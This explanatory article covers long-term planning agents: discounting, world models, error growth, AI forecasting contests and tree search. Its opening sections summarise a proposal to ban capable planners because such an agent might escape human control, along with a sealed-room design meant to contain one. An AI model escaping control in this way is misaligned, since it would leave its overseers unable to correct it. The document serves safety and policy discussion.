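# Long-Term Planning Agents: What AI Needs to Plan Over Long Horizons, and Why It Might Outplan Humans

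## What a long-term planning agent is

A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an AI system that chooses among courses of action by how well it expects them to serve a goal over a long period. The term comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*. The article proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable LTPAs, arguing that an agent would have reason to escape human control if it planned far better than people.

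Planning is among the oldest subjects in AI. Chess programs have compared lines of play many moves deep for decades, but they plan no further than the end of the game. In recent years developers have connected large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, to browsers, email and programming tools, and have given them real-world tasks whose consequences can last for years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that there is no agreed definition of "agent". It treats systems as more or less agentic depending on how complex their goals and surroundings are and how much they plan, adapt and act on their own. A "CEO-AI" that could run a company unaided would be more agentic than a personal assistant. The LTPA definition takes only planning from these criteria and adds a condition about time.

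### What the definition takes in

A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and it ranks plan A above plan B when it expects A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The goal can be anything, and the definition doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. The host of the Center for AI Policy podcast read this definition to Michael Cohen, the article's lead author, in September 2024.

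Cohen's central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent tries actions and those that led to higher reward become more likely. But the definition doesn't require reward or training, so it also covers a program that searches through possible plans by some other method. *Michael Cohen*, a profile on the website of the AI safety organisation LawZero, describes his results as being about algorithms that plan explicitly over the long term with a learned model of the world, a wider class than RL agents.

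A climate model that projects temperatures to the year 2100 is not an LTPA, because it only predicts and doesn't choose actions. Cohen also distinguishes LTPAs from models that purely imitate human writing. Predicting a person's next word may take more skill than the person has, but the resulting text is little better at advancing a goal than what the person would have written. A recommender system that shows whatever a user is most likely to click does choose, but it is not an LTPA either, because its choices are based only on the immediate result. Cohen (2026), in the abstract of the talk *The loss of control of AI*, lists imitation and short-sightedness among the ways to keep control of advanced AI, but adds that they seem to unavoidably make a system less capable.

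Today's chatbots and coding agents are hard to classify. In 2024 Cohen called language models a weak sort of reinforcement learner whose strength came from imitating text. That description fits less well each year, because developers now also use RL to improve mathematical reasoning and tool use. The word "designed" is also a problem, since a network may learn to plan during training although nobody designed it to. The definition could instead depend on whether a system actually ranks plans by their distant results, but a regulator would then have to rely on tests, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests of very capable LTPAs would reveal their dangerous tendencies. LTPAs are not dangerous by definition. Cohen grants that some would be "not only benign but magnificent", but he thinks nobody knows how to build those.

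### Rewards and how far ahead they count

RL has a standard way to state how far ahead an agent looks. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, illustrates the terms involved. Its *policy*, the rule by which it picked actions, was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers. The network took in what the system had observed so far and gave a probability for each possible action (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one whole game. The *reward* was a score for winning and for events on the way, such as collecting resources. Over ten months, the system played mostly against itself, while the training algorithm made actions that had earned more reward more likely.

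Such an agent must somehow weigh a small reward now against a larger one later. The usual method is to add up all future rewards and shrink each according to its delay. In the notation of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), with R₁ for the reward after the next step, the total is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and the total can be infinite if the task never ends. In between, each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more. An agent that earns one point at every step for ever has a total of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

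The same quantity, 1/(1−γ), serves as the agent's effective horizon in steps. One way to see why is to read γ = 0.99 as a 1% chance at each step that everything stops, in which case the agent can expect to collect 100 rewards. The boundary is soft: when γ is close to 1, about 63% of the total weight falls inside it and the rest trails off beyond. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a study of agents that tune another program's settings, suggests that in training an agent almost ignores what lies past it. Small changes in γ matter a great deal:

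| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 0.99984 | 6,300 | 0.85 |

The last row shows the setting used for OpenAI Five. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), the developers chose such a high value to favour destroying towers and winning over quick gains. The system acted 7.5 times a second, so 6,300 steps took 14 minutes of play. At the start of a 45-minute game, the reward for winning still counted for about 4% of its full value.

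A longer horizon can change which action looks best, and a still longer one can change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive steps, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.1 this value is 4.5, so the agent goes left. At γ = 0.5 it is 12.5, so the agent goes right, because the loss comes one step later and counts half as much as the gain. At γ = 0.9 it is 4.5 again, so the agent goes left. The agent with the middle horizon therefore gets a total undiscounted reward of 0, while the agents with shorter and longer horizons get 10.

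For language models, the policy is the model itself and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward typically comes once, at the end, such as for a correct answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that developers commonly set γ to 1, since every attempt has a finite length. The end of the attempt then limits the horizon, because nothing that happens afterwards earns reward. Some methods for training agents over many turns do discount, and *ProCredit* (2026) shows the drawback. At γ = 0.95, an action 20 turns before the end gets only 36% of the final reward as credit, so the same early action earns less in a longer attempt. Two models trained with that setting made attempts that were on average 9% and 20% shorter than under a common training method. The more discounting shortened the attempts, the more accuracy fell, mostly on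 medium and hard tasks.

### Being able to plan far ahead, and having a reason to

A discount factor fixes what an agent counts. How well the agent foresees is a separate matter, and either can exist without the other.

Cohen has designed an agent that has foresight but no distant goal. It works in separate episodes, inside a sealed room with a person. The person presses a button to leave, which ends the episode before the door opens. An intelligent enough agent might understand how its actions would affect the whole world, but it would have no reason to plan for effects outside the room, because they couldn't change its reward.

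The more familiar case is the reverse, an agent that has a distant goal but no means of planning for it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested language-model agents on tasks where success depended on the whole sequence of steps. The agents had full information about the situation, the effect of each action and a score for each step. Some had no means of planning and took the best-scoring next step. They lost accuracy rapidly as the task required them to look further ahead, because some steps scored well but didn't lead to the goal. Agents that simulated what would follow each step lost accuracy more slowly.

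An LTPA in the full sense needs both foresight and a distant goal. The combination matters for safety as well as performance, since Cohen's sealed room works by removing the distant goal without reducing the agent's foresight.

### Hours of work, number of steps, and delay

"Long" has several meanings in this field, and they come apart easily.

One measure is task length, the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, rates models on this scale in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, largely because it takes fewer actions. It often writes in one go the code that a person would write, run and revise, so a two-hour task may take it only a handful of steps. METR also requires the parts of a long task to be connected. A thousand separate one-hour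 mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

A task that takes longer does not necessarily have more steps. A 45-minute game of Dota 2 took OpenAI Five about 20,000 steps, whereas a game of chess lasts about 80 moves and can take two masters an afternoon. A task with many steps may also require little planning. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the version with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. A simple rule determines every move, so the difficulty is in making no mistakes.

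There is also the delay before anyone knows the outcome. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the outcome is how much a listener engages with a show over the following 60 days. Recommending a show is a single quick step, but its result isn't known for two months.

The definition of an LTPA concerns how far into the future results count, which is closest to delay. Discount factors express the horizon in steps, and METR measures it in hours of human work. Converting between these measures depends on the agent's pace. At γ = 0.999 the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, which was a little over two minutes for OpenAI Five and would be nearly three years for an agent that made one decision a day. A Spotify recommender that ranks shows by their 60-day result nearly meets the literal definition, even though its plans are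 only one action long.

### Long tasks, long context and long-term memory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that researchers use "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably when writing about language-model agents. The survey defines a long-horizon task as one that requires many successive actions. A long-context model has a large context window, meaning it can attend to a lot of text at once. A system has long-term memory if information available at one point remains available at a later step or in a later session.

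A system can have any of these without the others. The software around a model, called its *harness*, runs the model's tools and stores its notes. It can carry a long task through a short context window by summarising as it goes, though a summary may omit a detail that later matters. A model with a very large window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank. A chatbot that remembers its user's dietary preferences has some long-term memory, but it may only ever do short tasks, such as suggesting dinner. A larger context window may remove one obstacle to long-term planning, but it is not by itself progress in long-term planning.

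### A company to run

Suppose an online kitchen equipment company with eight employees is losing money. Its owners put an AI agent in charge and tell it to make the company profitable within three years.

The delay is up to three years. The number of steps depends on what counts as a step. If the agent reads, sends or changes 200 things each working day, and each counts as a step, it will take about 150,000 steps over three years. A discount factor of 0.999 would then give it a horizon of one working week. Task length is the hardest of the three to determine. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work asks in a note (METR, 2026) whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project under a manager's normal feedback, or do the job with no feedback. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with people, so they cannot answer this question.

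To do the job, the agent would have to predict what a price rise would do to sales, whether a competitor would match it, and how long the cash would last. It would have to choose between options that each lead to many further decisions, such as cutting the range to the few products that make money or borrowing to launch a new one. It would have to carry out the plan through thousands of orders, contracts and conversations, in which one misplaced digit can cost a month's margin. And it would have to remember in the twentieth month what it promised a supplier in the second, and why it rejected a plan that now looks attractive again.

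The agent would also have to learn. Monthly accounts give hints, but they can mislead, since a company that stops advertising looks healthier for a while. The result the owners asked for is a single figure that comes only once and depends on thousands of decisions and a good deal of luck. The agent would have to work out from that figure which of its decisions to repeat.

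## Predicting what actions will lead to

Suppose the agent running the kitchen equipment company is considering a 10% price rise. It first needs to estimate what the rise would do. Researchers call what an agent uses to make such estimates its *world model*. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and test ideas on it before acting.

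A basic world model takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation. To look further ahead, the agent feeds that prediction back into the model with the next action, and repeats. This chain of predictions is called a *rollout*. For example, the agent might use the price rise to predict next week's sales, then use those sales to predict the stock left in the warehouse, then use the stock to predict the next order to the supplier, and so on until it predicts the bank balance at the end of the year.

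An agent can act well without predicting what its actions will lead to if it has a value function, which estimates how much reward it can still expect from a situation. But *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2022) points out that a value function applies only to the policy that produced the experience it was learned from, while a world model can be used to evaluate other policies too. This matters for long-term planning because the agent may have to compare plans that nobody has tried.

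### How small errors grow

Every prediction in a rollout after the first starts from a situation that is already slightly wrong. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single step. Let K be the most by which one step can multiply the gap between two situations. At each step the error carried over from before grows by a factor of at most K, and the model adds a new error of at most ε. Repeating this n times gives

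error after n steps ≤ ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Everything depends on K. With a one-step error of 1 unit, the bound works out as follows:

| | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| K = 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| K = 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | about 138,000 |

When K is below 1, the system's own dynamics shrink prediction errors over time. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so a poor prediction of its path still gives a good prediction of where it stops. Errors grow exponentially when K is above 1.

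The proof assumes that the model is accurate to within ε in every situation and for every action, that K is finite, and that the agent has fixed its sequence of actions in advance. K can be the stretching factor of the model or of the real world, whichever is smaller. Making a model smoother than the world lowers K, but it also makes the model's single-step errors larger. Real errors often partly cancel and stay below the bound, but in some simple systems they reach it.

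Measurements fit this picture. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested four world models on simple simulated physics. MoSim had relatively low error over short stretches, but its error grew exponentially as the rollout lengthened. The other three models' errors grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell with time, probably because the object came to rest, as the marble does.

An agent cares about situations only through the reward they bring, and a second classic result covers that. Luo and colleagues give it as the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. Let m be the most by which the model's probabilities for the next situation differ from the true ones, added up over all possible next situations, and let R be the largest reward in one step. If the model has the rewards right, then for any policy

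error in predicted total reward ≤ γmR / 2(1−γ)²

The error can therefore grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). With a very good model (m = 0.001) and R = 1, the prediction can be off by about 5 points out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of one working week for the agent running the company, it can be off by about 500 out of a possible 1,000.

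This too is a worst case, and Luo and colleagues note that a model's error is hard to check over every possible situation and action. A later version of the lemma uses the average error on the model's training data instead. It is more practical, but it adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Planning makes such departures likely. An agent that picks the plan with the best predicted result will tend to pick one whose result the model overestimates, and the model has been corrected least in situations its training data doesn't cover. Many developers therefore keep rollouts short, often below ten steps.

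Another response is to chain fewer predictions. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and predicts the outcome directly. It led to better choices than a one-step model did. But the outcome of many steps is harder to learn than the outcome of one, so the single large prediction may be less accurate. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) adds that it is hard for one model to cover many different numbers of steps, while a separate model for each number would split up the training data. Its method has a language model reason through the actions in order and record only what each one changes. Most facts about a situation stay the same after any given action, so the model does not have to predict them again and risk getting them wrong.

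### Learned simulators

Some world models learn to simulate a whole environment from video. The Dreamer agents, first developed at Google, learn such a simulator and then practise inside it. Most of the planning therefore happens during training, when the agent tries out many imagined futures. When it has to act, it follows the policy it learned from them.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. The test was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 one-hour attempts, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent built on a general vision-language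 model and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time.

The simulator is better than one might expect from those figures. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it, where the world model generated every image in response to the controls. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The best earlier simulator allowed 5, and it tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Two design choices helped keep small errors from building up. The network predicts clean images directly, because the more usual target left subtle flaws that accumulated from frame to frame. It also adds a little noise to its own past output before predicting further, so that it doesn't rely on that output completely.

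Dreamer 4 still covers only a short span of time. It attends to the last 9.6 seconds of play, and in its predictions, items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds. To get through a 20-minute task, it relied on a fixed list of intermediate goals, from collecting wood to mining the diamond. The developers had worked out the order and supplied the goals one at a time, so the agent only had to learn how to achieve each one.

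Google DeepMind's Genie models simulate a much wider range of scenes. Genie 4, announced in October 2026, generates photorealistic surroundings that a user can walk through and alter by typing. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. After that, details drift and objects change or vanish, as TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* describes. Two minutes may be enough for a robot to practise picking up a pan. But even longer video wouldn't be enough to predict a company's future, which depends mostly on things that aren't visible. Mint gives the example of a shop where a broken freezer at the back is spoiling the fish but never appears on camera.

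### Language models as predictors of events

Contracts, customers and competitors are easier to describe in words, so language models are the natural candidates for predicting them. A language model can serve directly as a world model by reading a description of the situation and an action, then writing what happens next. *From Word to World* (2025) observed that most tests of this had checked only one step at a time, which left open whether such models could keep their predictions consistent over many steps.

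Language models mostly can't yet predict what actions will lead to when several actors are involved. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested them on records of events, including games of Diplomacy, a board game in which all the players reveal their moves at once. After five steps of prediction, most models almost never got the situation exactly right, so the researchers had to switch to a measure that gives partial credit. Errors built up fastest when the models didn't know the other players' moves. Extra training on event records slowed the build-up.

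The same experiments tested whether models could predict what would have happened if a player had moved differently. Models that didn't know the other players' moves did poorly, while models that had both the extra training and the moves did far better. So part of the weakness is in predicting what others will do, which the company's agent must also do when it predicts whether a competitor will match its prices. More records would not fully fix this, because records don't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

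A world model also isn't always worth having. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) found that agents operating a computer gained little from simulating their actions if they already had a tutorial for the task. A tutorial records what someone else learned from their own predictions and mistakes, but there is seldom one for a long-term plan in business or politics.

### The limit from chaos

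A perfect world model would still need to know the present situation, and no measurement is exact. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ, then after a time t it is about δe^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches the largest size Δ that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives

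T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The time over which a forecast is useful grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so extending it takes very large improvements in precision. Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day, and the initial error is a hundredth of what is tolerable. The forecast is then useful for about 13 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 20. The atmosphere is the best-known case. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days out, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) in the Hindustan Times.

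The formula describes only small errors growing at an average rate, and nobody has a reliable value of λ for a market or a company, so the agent can't use it to calculate how many months ahead to plan. But the formula suggests that where events are chaotic, far more data and computing power would let an agent predict only modestly further ahead. Fresh observations help more, since each one resets the error. If the agent can revise its prices every month, it needs to predict only about a month of sales to set them well. It can't revise a five-year warehouse lease this way, so it needs to predict further ahead before signing one.

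### Why coarse predictions last longer

Nobody can forecast the weather three weeks from now, but climate models can project average temperatures for 2100 because an average can be predictable even when the individual values are not.

For example, suppose the kitchen equipment company has $240,000 in the bank and loses $20,000 in a typical month, give or take $15,000. Nobody can predict which customers will order a mixer next March. But the monthly surprises partly cancel, so after a year they add up to about $52,000 rather than twelve times $15,000. The company will probably run out of cash between the ninth and the fifteenth month, and thousands of different sequences of orders lead to that result. This coarse prediction is enough to decide whether to borrow or cut costs now.

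Coarse prediction fails when the surprises don't cancel out. If one hotel chain accounts for half the company's sales, the bank balance depends on whether one purchasing manager renews a contract, so the coarse prediction is no more reliable than the detailed one. A recession that hits all customers at once has the same effect.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building this into the design of world models. He argued that a model should predict an abstract summary of the next situation rather than every pixel or word, and learn to leave out whatever can't be predicted. Several such models would be stacked, with the lowest predicting in detail over short periods and each higher one predicting less detail over a longer period. In the company, a low level might predict a supplier's reply to an email, and a high level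 the cash position by quarter. A forecast three years ahead would then take 12 steps at the high level instead of one for each of the roughly 150,000 actions involved, so errors would compound over far fewer steps.

The hard part is learning what to leave out of a summary. Omitting the hotel contract, for example, would lead to confident but wrong predictions about cash. LeCun's paper proposed an architecture but did not test it over long periods. Dreamer 4's list of intermediate goals served a similar purpose, but people wrote the list.

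### How AI forecasts compare with human ones

Forecasting tournaments test this sort of coarse prediction on real events. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and this one had hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres, and points went to entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

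The Hindustan Times adds that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, FutureEval, which pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It selects the bot team on separate questions, which keeps lucky guesses on the shared ones from deciding who is in it. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members'. In spring 2026 the teams shared 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals' average lead per question has changed as follows:

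| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The gap took about a year to fall from 20 points. Individual professionals still have an advantage. Four of them beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Pooling more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

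Other evidence supports this. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It hasn't found language models to equal its own forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus as finding that professional forecasters lead by a large margin, which was true in most seasons up to mid-2025 but not in either season of 2026.

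### Years ahead, and the effects of one's own actions

All these contests look only months ahead. FutureEval's spring questions opened from January and resolved by May, and the Metaculus Cup has a horizon of four months. The owners of the kitchen equipment company asked for a result in three years. More skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. But some of what works over months may not work over years. Metaculus instructs its bots to put extra weight on things staying as they are, because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is better for questions about next month than for questions about 2029. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better than AI's over periods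 of years. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to know whether he is right.

The contests also test predictions of what will happen, while a planner needs to know what will happen *if* it takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts the blog's author consulted thought AIs were still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, but expected gradual improvement.

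Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Shops often cut prices because demand is falling, so a forecaster who learns only that a shop has cut its prices may rightly expect lower sales, even though the cut itself would tend to raise them. An agent that mistook this forecast for the effect of cutting prices would refuse to cut them when doing so would help. To choose well, it has to predict the effect of the cut separately from whatever usually leads shops to make one.

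Forecasting is more complicated when the agent's own actions affect the outcome. A Metaculus entrant can't change how many cars Tesla delivers, but an agent running a company has competitors who will respond to what it does. The outcome also depends on the agent's later decisions. Whether a loan saves the company depends on how the agent spends the money in the tenth month, so the agent can't predict the result of borrowing without some idea of what it would do next. Prediction over long periods therefore depends partly on search, or working out which later actions would be best.

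## Searching among plans and dividing them into parts

Suppose the agent running the kitchen equipment company faces twenty decisions over the next two years, with ten options each time. Using its world model to predict the result of every possible sequence and then choosing the best would take too long, because b options at each of d steps give bᵈ sequences, or 10²⁰ here. A computer that checked 70 million sequences a second would need about 45,000 years, and two more decisions would raise that to 4.5 million years.

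Planning researchers represent the possibilities as a tree, in which each situation branches into the ones that the available actions lead to. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) says that searching such a tree is the dominant way of modelling how people plan and has been just as influential in AI. The tree for a long task is too large to search completely, so planning methods differ mainly in which branches they leave out.

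### Leaving out branches

Some branches can't affect the decision, so a planner can drop them without risk. Chess programs do this with alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the agent has worked out that cutting costs would leave the company with at least $50,000 at the end of the year, whatever its main competitor does. It then considers a price war and finds one reply by the competitor that would leave only $20,000. If the agent expects the competitor to choose the most damaging reply, a price war is already the worse option, and the agent doesn't need to examine the other replies. In the best case, when the planner looks at the best options first, pruning reduces the number of sequences to roughly its square root, which shortens the search from 45,000 years to a few minutes.

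The method is safe only against an opponent who wants the exact opposite of what the planner wants. A chess opponent does, but a business competitor also cares about its own profits, and customers aren't opponents at all. Even in chess, Stockfish, which won a leading computer chess championship in 2016, also drops branches by rules of thumb that aren't guaranteed to be safe, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

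A planner can also stop searching before the end and use a value function to estimate the rest. If the agent looks three decisions ahead, it needs only 1,000 estimates, but its plan is only as good as those estimates. The 2016 version of Stockfish evaluated a chess position by adding up features such as the pieces on each side and the safety of the king. This total is misleading during an exchange of pieces, so the program played out any pending captures before using it. A company's bank balance the day before a large tax bill would mislead an agent in the same way.

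Without a value function, stopping early can be costly. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* gives a worst case for a planner that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps and counts everything beyond as zero. If R is the largest reward available in one step, then there are tasks in which

loss compared with the best plan ≥ R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 36 monthly decisions and a lookahead of three months, the planner can miss eight of the largest rewards. In these tasks each reward lies one step beyond what the planner can see, and by the time it comes into view the choice that leads to it has passed. A value function that recognised which situations lead to rewards would prevent the loss.

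### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), learned its value function instead of using one written by experts. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the probabilities limit the breadth of the search and the estimates limit its depth.

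AlphaZero uses these outputs in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the tree through many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The program adds this position to the tree and the network estimates its value. The program then averages the estimate into the score of every move that led there. After the simulations, it favours the move it tried most often.

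The program has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves it has hardly tried. A common rule, which *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* also uses, is to pick the action with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / (n + 1))

where Q is the action's average result so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the situation, and c sets how much to favour neglected actions. Suppose the company's agent has run 13 simulations. A price rise has an average result of 0.6 after 10 tries, and a loan has 0.5 after 3. With c = 1.4, the price rise gets 1.28 and the loan gets 1.62, so the next simulation explores the loan even though it looks worse. If the loan keeps doing worse, its score falls and the search returns to the price rise. AlphaZero's version of the rule also favours moves to which the network gives a high probability.

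This makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the figures don't show which needed less computing power. AlphaZero also used its searches for training. It played against itself, and the training algorithm adjusted the network to predict the results of the games and the moves that the search selected, which made later searches better.

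AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules, so it could simulate moves exactly. Its successor MuZero had to learn a world model, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero turns what it observes into a list of numbers and learns how each action changes them, rather than predicting what the board or screen will look like. These numbers only have to be good enough to predict the reward, the value and the likely next moves, so the model can leave out details that don't matter for planning.

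In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's level without knowing the rules. It still matched AlphaZero when both programs searched for 10 seconds a move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. Search helped much less in Atari video games, where the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model may have been less accurate there.

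MuZero also did well in Atari games when it followed its policy without searching, so the policy had apparently learned much of what the searches found during training. We therefore can't reliably judge how much planning went into a system's behaviour by whether it searches while it acts. The 2019 version also had an easier task than the company's agent would have. It treated every action as having one fixed result, and it didn't cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

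### Replanning after each action

After each action, MuZero observes the result and searches again from the new situation. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. The company's agent might plan a whole product launch but carry out only the first step, ordering samples, and plan again when they arrive. As with monthly price changes, the agent keeps correcting its predictions using new observations.

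Replanning also has drawbacks. Searching before each of the roughly 150,000 actions the agent takes over three years would take a lot of computation, and most of those actions are routine. An agent that replans constantly may also keep switching between two plans that look about equally good, spending effort to start each one but finishing neither.

### Dividing a plan into parts

People usually divide a long project into parts and plan each part separately, rather than planning it action by action. In RL, the usual building block is an *option*, which is a policy with rules for when it can start and when it ends. "Restock the warehouse" could be an option for the company's agent. It can start when stock is low, involves dozens of emails and orders, and ends when the delivery arrives. The agent can then plan using a few options, and its world model can predict the result of a whole option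 at once. In hierarchical planning, an agent first makes a rough plan out of subgoals and then a detailed plan for reaching each one.

Suppose the twenty decisions fall into four groups of five, for prices, stock, staff and the website, and no decision in one group affects the best choices in another. Each group has 10⁵ sequences, so the agent needs to check only 4 × 10⁵ in total, which would take the same computer less than a hundredth of a second instead of 45,000 years.

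But the search shrinks this much only if the groups are independent. If prices affect how much stock the company needs, the agent has to plan the ten decisions about prices and stock together. That means searching 10¹⁰ sequences, about 25,000 times as many as when the groups are independent. If all four groups affect one another, the agent has to search all 10²⁰ sequences again.

A well-known puzzle with three blocks shows how subgoals interfere. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The player may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

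- Suppose the player starts with the subgoal "A on B". The player moves C to the table and puts A on B. But B can't go onto C while A is on top of it, so the player has to take A off again.
- Suppose the player starts with "B on C". One move achieves this, but A is now underneath both of the other blocks, and the player has to take the tower apart to reach it.

The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. It takes only three moves, but a planner that completes one subgoal before starting the other can't find it, because the first move works towards "A on B" and the planner must then complete "B on C" before it can finish "A on B". An agent running a company can face the same problem. If it must have $100,000 in the bank by June and a full warehouse by September, it can reach the cash target by selling off stock, but it then has to spend the cash to replace that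 stock.

An agent can avoid some of this interference by choosing an order in which later subgoals don't undo earlier ones. When stacking blocks, it can first put every block on the table, then build each tower from the bottom up. This may take extra moves, but the agent never undoes a finished part. Few real projects have such a reliable order. For Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, the developers worked out the subgoals themselves, and finding a good list of subgoals is often the hardest part of the planning.

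### Steps that look good and end badly

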